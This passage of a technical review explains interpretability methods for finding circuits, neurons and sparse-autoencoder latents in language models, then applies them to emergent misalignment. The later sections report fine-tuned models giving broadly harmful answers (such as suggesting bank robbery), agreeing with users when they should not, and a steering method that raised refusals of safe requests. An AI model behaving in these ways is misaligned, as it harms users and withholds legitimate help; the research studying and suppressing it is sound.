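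Another method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and removes connections one at a time, without restoring any. It drops a connection if removing it changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. Suppose that a fall of 0.1 is below the threshold, so ACDC can remove either A or B, but not both. It removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Either result preserves most of the behaviour, but the list depends on the order of testing.

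Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with a method that ranks all connections once by their gradients and keeps the top k. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's selections recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy on a copying task, while the single ranking recovered 2% to 15% with the same number of connections. A single ranking can also keep connections that do not form a path from the input to the output, so redundancy may not be the main reason for the gap.

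### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

A single ranking can work very well with other units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The model's task was to choose the right verb form after prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like". They computed the ranking from 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types and tested it on 40 new pairs.

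The outcome is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a selected circuit, they set every other neuron to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (F(circuit) − F(nothing)) / (F(whole model) − F(nothing))

where F(nothing) is the outcome when all neurons have their average values. If the difference in scores is 4.0 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 95%. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit with averages and leaving the other neurons alone. The same formula should then give a value near zero.

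About 200 neurons came close to ideal on both tests. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons of this kind at each token position. The reverse test gives evidence about self-repair, because any neurons outside the circuit that could take over should have preserved some of the behaviour. For these simple sentences, the list apparently included most of the neurons that could produce the behaviour.

This circuit is much sparser than the 4% that Vig and colleagues found, partly because the two studies use "neuron" to mean different things. Within each layer, a block called the MLP computes a long list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes the results into the layer's output. Arora and colleagues used the numbers before the mixing, while Vig and colleagues studied values after it. When Arora and colleagues used the MLP's outputs instead, the circuits had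 to be about 100 times larger. They suggest that applying the nonlinear function to each number separately makes individual neurons more likely to take on distinct roles.

The choice of gradient method also mattered. Integrated gradients, a common remedy for saturation, averages the slope at several points between the two activation values. In the saturated attention example, ten points give an estimate of −0.42, much closer to the true −0.50 than −0.015 is, but they require ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor that applies on the current prompt. RelP gave smaller or more faithful circuits in almost every comparison, and neurons were about as sparse as SAE latents when it was used. But RelP holds attention weights fixed, so it misses a neuron's effect on which tokens a head attends to.

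The connections among neurons were less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A short list of mediators can therefore leave most of the causal graph unexplained.

They also examined how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons for this prompt. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. This is weaker evidence than the agreement test because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and set the factor separately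 for each group.

Another result is harder to attribute to such choices. Changing the activation of a single neuron, which responds to phrases about state capitals, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. Testing components one at a time can therefore still find some important components despite self-repair.

### The same behaviour, different lists

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether ACDC finds the same connections when the words change but the task does not. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. Running ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

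The circuits differed between bands, and even between sets of prompts from the same band. But connections that ACDC selected only for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Different circuits therefore do not imply that the model handles rare and common words differently. As a check, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and their tests detected the difference.

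They recommend repeating the selection and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, much as Jérolon and colleagues rank mediators by how often the lasso selects them. This favours connections that every solution needs. But if two connections can replace each other, each may appear in only half the runs, and the investigator could discard both.

Changing the sentence's structure may have a deeper effect. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should answer "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they clustered by wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

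One attention head in GPT-2 small helps produce the answer for both name orders, but it receives different information in each. When the correct name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, they supply more general cues about the sentence's structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are suggestive at best. Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuit for one order works for the other, so some of the differences may matter as little as those between rare and common words.

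This affects any ranking by average effect, because a component that has an effect for one name order but not the other shows only half that effect when averaged over a balanced set of prompts. Kramár and colleagues noticed a more extreme case, in which some components responded to only one name.

Models with the same accuracy can also differ in how many heads must be replaced to change their answers. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small on the same kind of task. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last word with those from a prompt that had a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. They had to replace three heads to make it switch more than 90% of the time, because no single head or pair among all 144 was enough. Two heads were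 enough in five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point.

Franco and colleagues found an average of 85 components in their circuits for this task in GPT-2 small. The two figures are compatible because He and colleagues counted the heads needed to transfer the answer while the rest of the model ran normally, whereas Franco and colleagues also traced the earlier components that provided input to those heads. A claim that a behaviour is sparse is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the components were counted.

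He and colleagues also measured how often a selected set looks better than it is. They set thresholds half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so any claim to have found a set above the threshold would be false. Testing every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and reporting the best would lead to such a claim 38% of the time, or 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. This happens because the same prompts are used to select the set and to estimate its success rate. HIMA has the same problem, since it computes its p-values from the data used to select the sites.

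Their alternative accumulates evidence from new prompts until the chance of a false claim is at most 5%, allowing for the number of sets considered. In seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a set of heads no larger than a given size was sufficient. Each took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Showing that no smaller set was sufficient took more interventions. Ruling out every head on its own took about 1,000, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

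## Does correlation find the latents that change the output?

Patching and its gradient approximation rank a component by how changing it affects the output. Investigators more often choose SAE latents by how strongly they vary with the behaviour, then steer or ablate them. Guo and colleagues measured how well such associations predict the effects of these edits, and worked out why the associations and effects can differ.

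### One prompt behind both the latent and the output

A latent and the output can be correlated merely because the same prompt drives both. In Guo and colleagues' simplest example, the prompt always sets two activations to the same value, and the output equals the second. The first activation predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not change the output.

An epidemiologist would try to adjust for the common cause, but adjustment only works if the two activations sometimes vary separately. In the example they never do, so regression cannot identify which one the output depends on. Adjustment should otherwise be easier in a language model than in people, because no confounder is hidden. Everything about the prompt that reaches the later layers passes through the activations at the SAE's layer, and the investigator can record them all.

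### Observations that fit any effect

The paper's Proposition 1 generalises this problem. Suppose an investigator has two prompts, with activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The function

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + t·x₂

fits both observations for every value of t. Raising x₂ by one changes the output by t, so the effect of that edit could be any number, positive or negative.

With more prompts, the observed activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign unless the average edit is a weighted sum of differences between the prompts' activations. One can prove this by adding to the model's true function a linear term that is zero on all the observed activations but changes along the average edit. The limit applies to every score computed from such observations, including correlations, rank tests and the knockoff statistics that Enkhbayar used on Pythia-70M.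 It does not apply to gradients, because a backward pass through the network gives its slope in every direction.

Whether an edit falls outside the observed variation depends on the number and variety of the prompts. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, a correct answer and a length in tokens, because a slope fitted across groups would mostly reflect differences between answers and lengths. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations varied in at most ten directions, while each token position has at least 768 dimensions. The median steering edit had over 99.9% of its length outside the observed variation. A random direction would give nearly the same figure, so the figure reflects the small size of the groups more than any property of SAE latents. With enough varied prompts, the activations could vary in every direction. The proposition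 would then no longer apply, though the estimates might still be very imprecise.

### Three ways for a regression slope to go wrong

To put association and intervention on the same scale, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe. This is a regression of the output on a single number, the extent to which the activations at the last token point in the latent's decoder direction. The slope times the average size of an edit is the change in output that the probe implies, P. The intervention attribution, G, multiplies the edit on each prompt by the gradient on that prompt and then averages. Their Theorem 1 splits the gap exactly:

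P − G = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

The table gives one example of each term. In the first and third, the activation takes its two values equally often. The last column shows the average change in output from making the edit.

| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | P | G | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variables | x₁ and x₂, always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
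| Covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first example, the straight line between the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The second example is the case of the two equal activations. The probe attributes the effect of x₂ to x₁, much as a regression on one methylation site attributes the effects of neighbouring sites to that site.

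The covariance arises because ablation removes more where a latent is more active. In the third example, it removes nothing on one prompt, where the slope is 0, and 2 on the other, where the slope is 1. The average edit times the average slope is −0.5, while the average of the products is −1, so the covariance is −0.5. The covariance is large for latents that are rarely active. It exceeded the rest of the ablation attribution for 17% to 52% of the latents the study examined, depending on the model. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so its covariance is zero.

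The theorem explains the distance between the probe and the gradient, but the gradient is only an approximation of the effect. In the third example, the probe happens to give the exact effect, while the gradient gives twice the effect. Experiments are needed to find out which is closer in a real model.

### Four models, eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues ran these experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language, giving antonyms, adding numbers and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations for the task.

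They first steered the ten latents per task with the largest probe slopes, each by a quarter of a standard deviation. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times the real effect per unit of steering, and it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the latents, depending on the model. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases and was almost exactly the right size.

This agreement is expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. These steps changed the answer's probability by a median of well under a tenth of a percent, which is too little to be useful in practice. Guo and colleagues therefore tried larger steps on latents selected by a statistical importance score. With a step equal to the latent's largest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half of its own size for 4% to 24% of latents. With a step five times as large, this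 rose to 65% to 74%.

For these latents, the probe's slope was typically 22 to 36 times the attribution. Sampling error explains part of this gap. Even if the two quantities were really equal, error in the slopes alone would have produced ratios of about 4 to 15 and at least as many disagreements in sign as the study found.

Ablating one latent at a time is a stricter test because the size of the edit was not chosen to suit the gradient. The gradient predicted the right sign for 91% to 97% of the non-zero effects, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The gradient's average error was also smaller in every model. In GPT-2, for example, it was 0.03 standard deviations, against 0.33 for the probe.

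The probe's 17% to 35% sign agreement is below the 50% expected by chance, mostly because the probe often predicted no change, which the study counts as a wrong sign. The probe reads only the last token, so it misses the many latents that are active only on earlier ones. Where both the probe and the attribution were clearly different from zero, their average signs agreed for 217 of 331 combinations of latent and task (66%), which is better than chance but still a poor guide to an intervention. Probes on activity averaged over all tokens no longer missed the latents active only on earlier tokens, but they still greatly overstated the attribution.

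### Which latents to choose

An investigator who can run only a few interventions needs a good ranking more than accurate predictions. Guo and colleagues had 28 combinations of model and task in which the importance score selected at least two latents. The table shows how many times each measure gave the top rank to the latent with the largest steering response per unit of steering. Choosing at random would find that latent in about 3 of the 28 combinations.

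| Size of the steering step | Attribution | Probe slope | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| Ten standard deviations | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest observed activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Five times the largest activation | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two observational measures did no better than chance. The attribution did much better until the steps became very large, although it had the advantage of using the prompts on which the study measured the response.

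Guo and colleagues also used six different rules to choose sets of up to ten latents for each task, then ablated each set on prompts not used to compute the attributions. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations. On Gemma-2-9B, ablating the attribution set changed the answer's log-probability by 2.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.03 for the set with the largest probe slopes.

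Attribution's advantage over the importance score was less certain. Attribution did better in 23 of the 28 combinations but worse on average on Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers allowed for variation between tasks, the interval for the difference ran from −0.18 to 1.44. Some statistics computed from observations may therefore find influential latents about as well as gradients do, even if they cannot predict the size of the effects.

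The comparison favours the attribution rule, because it picks the set with the largest predicted ablation effect and success is measured by the size of that effect. The gradient's predictions held on the new prompts, but it is not surprising that the rule beat others that were not designed to maximise this measure. The measure also does not distinguish effects that help the correct answer from those that harm it. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their main results.

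In mediation terms, ablation and steering test only the second path, from the latent to the output. A latent that is equally active on "The key" and "The keys" may have a large ablation effect without mediating any of the difference in output between the two prompts. Attribution patching covers both paths because it multiplies the gradient by the difference in the latent's activation between the prompts.

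### CorrSteer: correlate first, steer afterwards

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) select SAE latents by correlation, then test them by intervention. They have the model answer questions, record the latents while it writes, and correlate each latent with whether the answer was right. They then steer with the latent that has the highest positive correlation in each layer, at a strength equal to its average activation on correct answers. A pruned version keeps only the latents that improve results on validation questions.

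This is marginal screening on the scale of a methylation study, with about 426,000 latents in Gemma-2-2B and 4,000 questions for most tasks. It takes about nine minutes on one graphics card and needs no gradients. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B as percentages, with standard deviations over repeated runs where these are large.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | One latent per layer | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
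| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| BBQ (social bias), ambiguous questions | 59.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | 75.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 66.1 ± 20.2 |
| XSTest (telling safe requests from unsafe) | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
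| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 54.4 | 40.3 ± 24.4 | 53.1 |

The large gain on HarmBench is also among the least stable, probably because only 108 requests were available. With so few requests, some unrelated latent would have a correlation of roughly 0.4 by chance. With 4,000 questions, that correlation falls to about 0.08, so confounding is a bigger concern than chance on the other tasks.

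Cho and colleagues measure side effects by the share of changed answers that became wrong. On MMLU the share was 21%, compared with 41% for fine-tuning, which reached about the same accuracy. On GSM8K it was 74%.

In a test of different steering strengths, the normal strength raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 46% to 60%, and the share of safe requests that it refused from 2% to 22%. Cho and colleagues describe the result as a targeted improvement in safety, but refusals of safe requests rose more, which is consistent with the model refusing more requests of both kinds.

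The gain on MMLU also has a simple explanation. Forcing the unsteered model to answer with one of the letters A to D raised its accuracy to 55.4%, compared with 56.3% for steering in the same run. Fixing the answer format was therefore enough to produce about three quarters of the gain. However, when Cho and colleagues removed the latents that seemed to concern formatting, they kept 89% of the average gain. But latents with descriptions such as "medical" or "mathematical" might also make the model more likely to give a valid letter, and we can't rule this out from the descriptions alone.

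Pruning gives some idea of how many highly correlated latents help when steered. On Llama-3.1-8B, 87 of 155 latents (56%) passed the pruning test across five tasks, ranging from 5 of 31 on MMLU-Pro to 27 of 31 on HarmBench. If the rule accepts any improvement, however small, a latent with no real effect would pass nearly half the time. On Gemma-2-2B, the unpruned version scored higher than the pruned one on five of the eight benchmarks, so pruning's causal test contributed less to the gains than the method's description suggests.

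When Cho and colleagues shuffled the labels or chose latents at random as controls, accuracy on MMLU fell to about 6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so this is well below chance, though they call it close to chance. Steering in these controls evidently stopped the model from giving usable answers. Selecting latents by their correlation with success did avoid such destructive latents. To show that it also finds helpful ones, a control would need to steer random latents at a strength that still lets the model give usable answers.

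They also tried subtracting the latents most negatively correlated with success. If those latents caused the errors, accuracy should have risen. Subtracting a single latent changed almost nothing, but subtracting one per layer cut accuracy on the unambiguous BBQ questions from 75% to 12%.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, applied the method to DeepSeek-7B-Chat and found no gain on MMLU. They also trained their own SAEs, picked 300 latents by activation frequency and correlation with correctness, and ablated them one at a time. The average change in calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was about 0.01 percentage points. Steering with 128 of the latents that had done best under ablation slightly lowered accuracy.

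Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is spread over many parts of the model. Their evidence is that a neural network trained on whole activation vectors raised DeepSeek's accuracy on MMLU from 51% to 54%. But this network corrects the answer probabilities after the model has computed them, without changing the activations. The improvement shows that the activations contain information about which answer is right. The model might not use that information, and then there would be no mediator to find, whether concentrated or spread out.

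### Latents that match a concept but are never active

Investigators also identify latents by estimating the direction of a concept in the model's activations and looking for a latent whose decoder points the same way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this method in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. A feature counts as found if some latent's direction has a cosine of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction, ignoring the sign.

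In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features passed the cosine test, but for two of them the matching latent was never active when the feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 features passed, and three of those had inactive latents. Bal's abstract gives a much higher share of inactive latents for the poor SAE, 77%, but that figure comes from an earlier run and includes matches that failed the cosine test.

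The five failures had the same cause. The toy network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one latent for the line, and since a latent cannot be negative, it was active for only one of the two features. Ignoring the sign made the latent look like a match for both. A rule that took the sign into account would have avoided all five errors.

Ablating such a latent did nothing to the second feature, because there was no activity to remove, but steering it in the negative direction raised that feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the others on average. A latent can therefore have no effect when ablated but a large effect when steered, so the test has to use the kind of edit the investigator intends to make.

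Bal then tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven passed, and one of those had an inactive latent, but seven concepts are too few to estimate how common this is. More worryingly, one latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### Screening by a trial amplification

An intervention that takes little compute can also serve as the screen. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text it writes. They compute an output score for each latent by amplifying it once on a neutral prompt and examining how the output changes. Dropping the latents with low scores made steering two to three times as effective and about as good as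 supervised methods. A language model rated the steered text for relevance and fluency.

A trial amplification tests the latent at a strength closer to the one used in steering, where the gradient often fails to predict the effect. But it needs a separate run for each latent, which means 16,384 runs for the Gemma-2-2B layer that Guo and colleagues studied. An investigator could first use gradients to shorten the list of latents, as Kramár and colleagues recommend for patching.

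The length of the final list matters more here than in a statistical screen. Fan and Lv could keep many irrelevant variables because a penalised regression would remove most of them afterwards. An investigator who steers with the whole list also steers with every latent selected by mistake. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ranking methods on three tasks, and steering did not improve consistently with any of them as the number of latents grew. Beyond some point, latents that had little effect or worked in the wrong direction outweighed the useful ones.

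## From fine-tuning data to misaligned answers: screening latents by how much they changed

A language model fine-tuned on harmful answers about one narrow subject can start giving harmful answers about many others. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and they called it emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for the latents responsible. Their study can be read as a mediation analysis in which the exposure is the bad training data, the candidate mediators are SAE latents, and the outcome is the share of misaligned answers.

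Each training set contained 6,000 requests with answers, about code or one of eight subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on wrong answers caused misalignment in every subject, and fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers measured misalignment by giving each model 44 prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and scores of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

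### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The SAE had 2.1 million latents for the middle layer of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues narrowed them down in four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 prompts, average each latent over all tokens, and subtract the original model's average.
2. Average these changes over nine models fine-tuned on bad data, and keep the 1,000 latents that increased most.
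3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000, at 0.4 times the typical size of the layer's activations, and keep the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. Steer with each of the 40 at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, choose the highest strength that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten latents with the strongest effects.

At one answer per prompt, steering with 1,000 latents takes 44,000 answers. Steering with all of them would take over 90 million.

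The table lists the ten latents, each named for the texts on which it is most active. The first four had the largest steering effects. The last column ranks the latents by their change on examples from the fine-tuning data rather than on the 44 prompts.

| Latent | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
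| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Fan fiction with conflict | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| The opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

The size of a latent's change is a rough guide to its steering effect. The four latents with the strongest steering effects all rank in the top 100 by change on the 44 prompts, which would be very unlikely if change and effect were unrelated. But a list of 100 would have missed the other six of the ten strongest, and none of the nine latents that increased more than the toxic persona latent is among those ten.

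The latent that stood out, the toxic persona latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Steering the original model towards this latent produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and the fine-tuned models' misaligned answers were suppressed when they were steered away from it.

### What the two halves of the procedure measure

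Ranking latents by their change in activation amounts to ranking them by α. Both models read the same prompts and the researchers chose the training data, so no hidden common cause can explain the difference. HIMA ranks methylation sites by β, and HIMA2 ranks them by αβ. A screen on α alone keeps every latent that fine-tuning changes, whether or not it affects the answers, so the next step has to remove the irrelevant ones.

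That next step, steering, replaces the regression coefficient β with an intervention. The paper also found that the change in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. A harmless marker of bad training data could do the same, just as methylation at cg05575921 may only mark smoking. Steering helps rule this out, because steering with a harmless marker would not produce misaligned answers.

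Steering shows what a latent can do at the chosen strength, which may differ from what it did in the fine-tuned model. Suppose fine-tuning raises a latent by 1 unit and increases the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 30%. In the original model, adding 1 unit produces 2% misaligned answers and adding 10 units produces 40%. The latent's indirect effect is only 2 percentage points, even though steering by 10 units seems to explain the whole effect of fine-tuning. Patching would measure the indirect effect directly by giving the latent in one model the value it has in the other on the same text.

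Misalignment does not seem to increase linearly with the activation of the toxic persona latent. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the latent was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad data made up between 25% and 75% of the total. The latent's activation may therefore have to pass a threshold, or other changes may have to accompany it. Wang and colleagues suggest using the latent as an early warning, which would work in either case.

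They also tested why fine-tuning increases this latent's activation. Steering the original model towards the latent made the bad answers in the training data more probable and almost all sets of correct answers less probable. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours activating the latent, which supports the claim that the first path is causal.

Retraining on good data reversed the misalignment quickly. After 35 steps of four examples each, a model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time if the new examples were secure code, and 0.5% if they were correct health advice. The latent's activation also fell, though after the health advice it remained above its original level. Retraining changes many latents at once, so this does not isolate the role of any one latent. Response length may also have affected how fast the model seemed to recover. *An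 Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models at first seemed to recover after very few good examples, but that differences in response length largely explained the speed.

### Mediators that this screen misses

The ranking keeps only latents whose average activation rises, so it misses any whose fall contributes to misalignment. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same method to the 1,000 latents that had fallen most. The latent that fell furthest is most active where the assistant's reply begins. Raising it again reduced the misaligned models' misaligned answers to below 1%, with under 1% incoherent, and no other latent worked as well. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when lowered in the original model. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and a test in the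 original model alone could have missed them even if the ranking had included them.

Averaging can also hide a mediator. A latent that goes from 0 to 10 on one token in 200 has an average increase of only 0.05. It would rank below a latent that rises by 0.1 on every token, even if the answer depends heavily on that single token. Increases on some prompts can also cancel decreases on others.

A latent is harder to screen when it barely changes but the later layers start to use it differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that two models can differ in how they use the features they share. The invented figures below show how the screen would handle such a latent.

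| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Misaligned answers per unit of activation | 0 points | 20 points |
| Misaligned answers that depend on the latent | 0 points | 22 points |

The change of 0.1 would put this latent far down the ranking. Steering the original model would not reveal it either, because that model's later layers do not respond to it. Returning the latent to 1.0 in the fine-tuned model removes 2 points of misalignment, while ablating it removes all 22. Only the 2 points are strictly an indirect effect. The other 20 come from an interaction between exposure and mediator, and would occur even if fine-tuning had left the latent's activation unchanged. Someone who wants to stop the behaviour would still want to find this latent.

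The procedure also covers only one layer, and the SAE learned its latents before the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning creates a new direction or acts mainly in another layer, the list may not include a latent that represents the change.

### Ranking latents by attribution

Wang and colleagues' ranking needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced it with a ranking that needs only one model. They took a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to making the misaligned answer more likely than the aligned one.

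For one answer and one token of the prompt, the attribution of a latent with decoder direction d is

−(g · d) × ((h − h̄) · d)

where h is the activation vector, h̄ is its average over many other prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's log-loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. The product estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along d returned to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this over the tokens of the prompt and subtract the attribution for the aligned answer from that for the misaligned one.

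Suppose the activation along d is 3 and its average is 1. If the gradient along d is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the aligned one, the attributions are 0.4 and −0.2, and the difference is 0.6. The model reads the same prompt before both answers, so h is the same for both and only the gradients differ. The score is high when the prompt moves a latent away from its average and changing that latent affects the two answers differently. An unusually inactive latent can also score highly if raising it would make the misaligned answer less likely.

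This ranking estimates each latent's effect on the outcome and leaves out the exposure. It can find the latent in the invented example above if the prompts make that latent more active than average, because the gradient comes from the fine-tuned model and reflects how that model uses the latent. But it can equally select a latent that fine-tuning did not affect. It also misses latents that act only while the model writes its answer, because the calculation uses only the prompt's tokens.

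Some of the highest-scoring latents had directions closest to the words "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with the top 100 latents by attribution and the top 100 by change in activation. More latents on the attribution list than on the activation list moved models towards or away from misalignment, and the average effect was larger. The same was true for a second behaviour, in which a model endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

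The comparison shows that attribution is the better choice for an investigator who can test only 100 latents. The comparison is less informative about longer lists, since six of the ten latents in the first study ranked outside the top 100 by change in activation. Attribution also needs examples of the bad behaviour, whereas the change in activation on the training data can raise suspicion before anyone has seen a misaligned answer.

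One latent ranked first by attribution for both behaviours. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because it is active on heated political argument. It also had the largest steering effect on both lists, adding 53 points of misalignment and 40 points of unwanted agreement. Its strong effect on two different behaviours suggests that it controls a general tone, and that steering with it would affect much else besides misalignment.

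### Replications in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the screen on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, instead of with the original model. This contrast is better because it cancels out changes that any fine-tuning on medical text would cause.

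They chose 25 to 39 latents per model from the 200 per subject that increased most, selecting those whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes. Of these 126 latents, 25 caused misalignment when steered. In three of the models, the chosen latents produced an average of 2% to 5% misaligned answers at their best strength, while random latents from the same lists of 200 produced 0.2% or less. The descriptions were therefore important for finding the causal latents, and a large change in activation was weak evidence by itself that a latent caused misalignment.

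Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between a latent's rank by change and its steering effect, but they compared only latents that had passed the first cut. To test whether that cut was useful, they would also have had to steer with latents ranked too low to pass it.

Their results also show that a latent's ability to cause misalignment does not establish that fine-tuning acted through it. The strongest latent in Gemma 3 made 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad data produced at most 35%. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that were best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning apparently produced it by another route.

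### Blocking the mediators during training

A direct test of mediation is to apply the exposure while preventing the mediator from responding. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B. They started with the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most, and kept those that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again, penalising any movement of the 20 latents in the harmful direction.

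Averaged over six subjects, this reduced misalignment by 93%, while the models still learned most of the narrow bad behaviour in their training data. Penalising the 20 latents that changed most, without testing them by steering, worked only partially, and penalising random latents did not work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured these effects on new prompts. At high penalties, the reduction was larger on the prompts they had used to choose the latents. Wang and colleagues measured steering effects on the same 44 prompts they used for selection, so their results may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

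The penalty changes what the model learns, so the 93% figure does not measure how much of an ordinary model's misalignment passes through these latents. After longer training, with two passes through the data at one penalty strength, about 32% of answers were misaligned again, although the 20 latents had stayed close to their original values. When the researchers replaced the whole activation vector at the same layer with the original model's, for every token of the answer, misalignment fell to zero. The behaviour therefore still passed through that layer, but in directions that the 20 latents did not cover. The researchers searched again and found other latents there with about 60% of the steering effect of the first set, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower.

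Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, came closer to measuring an indirect effect. They worked with three versions of a small Qwen model, fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. In each version, they replaced the outputs of five selected attention heads with those of the original model on the same text.

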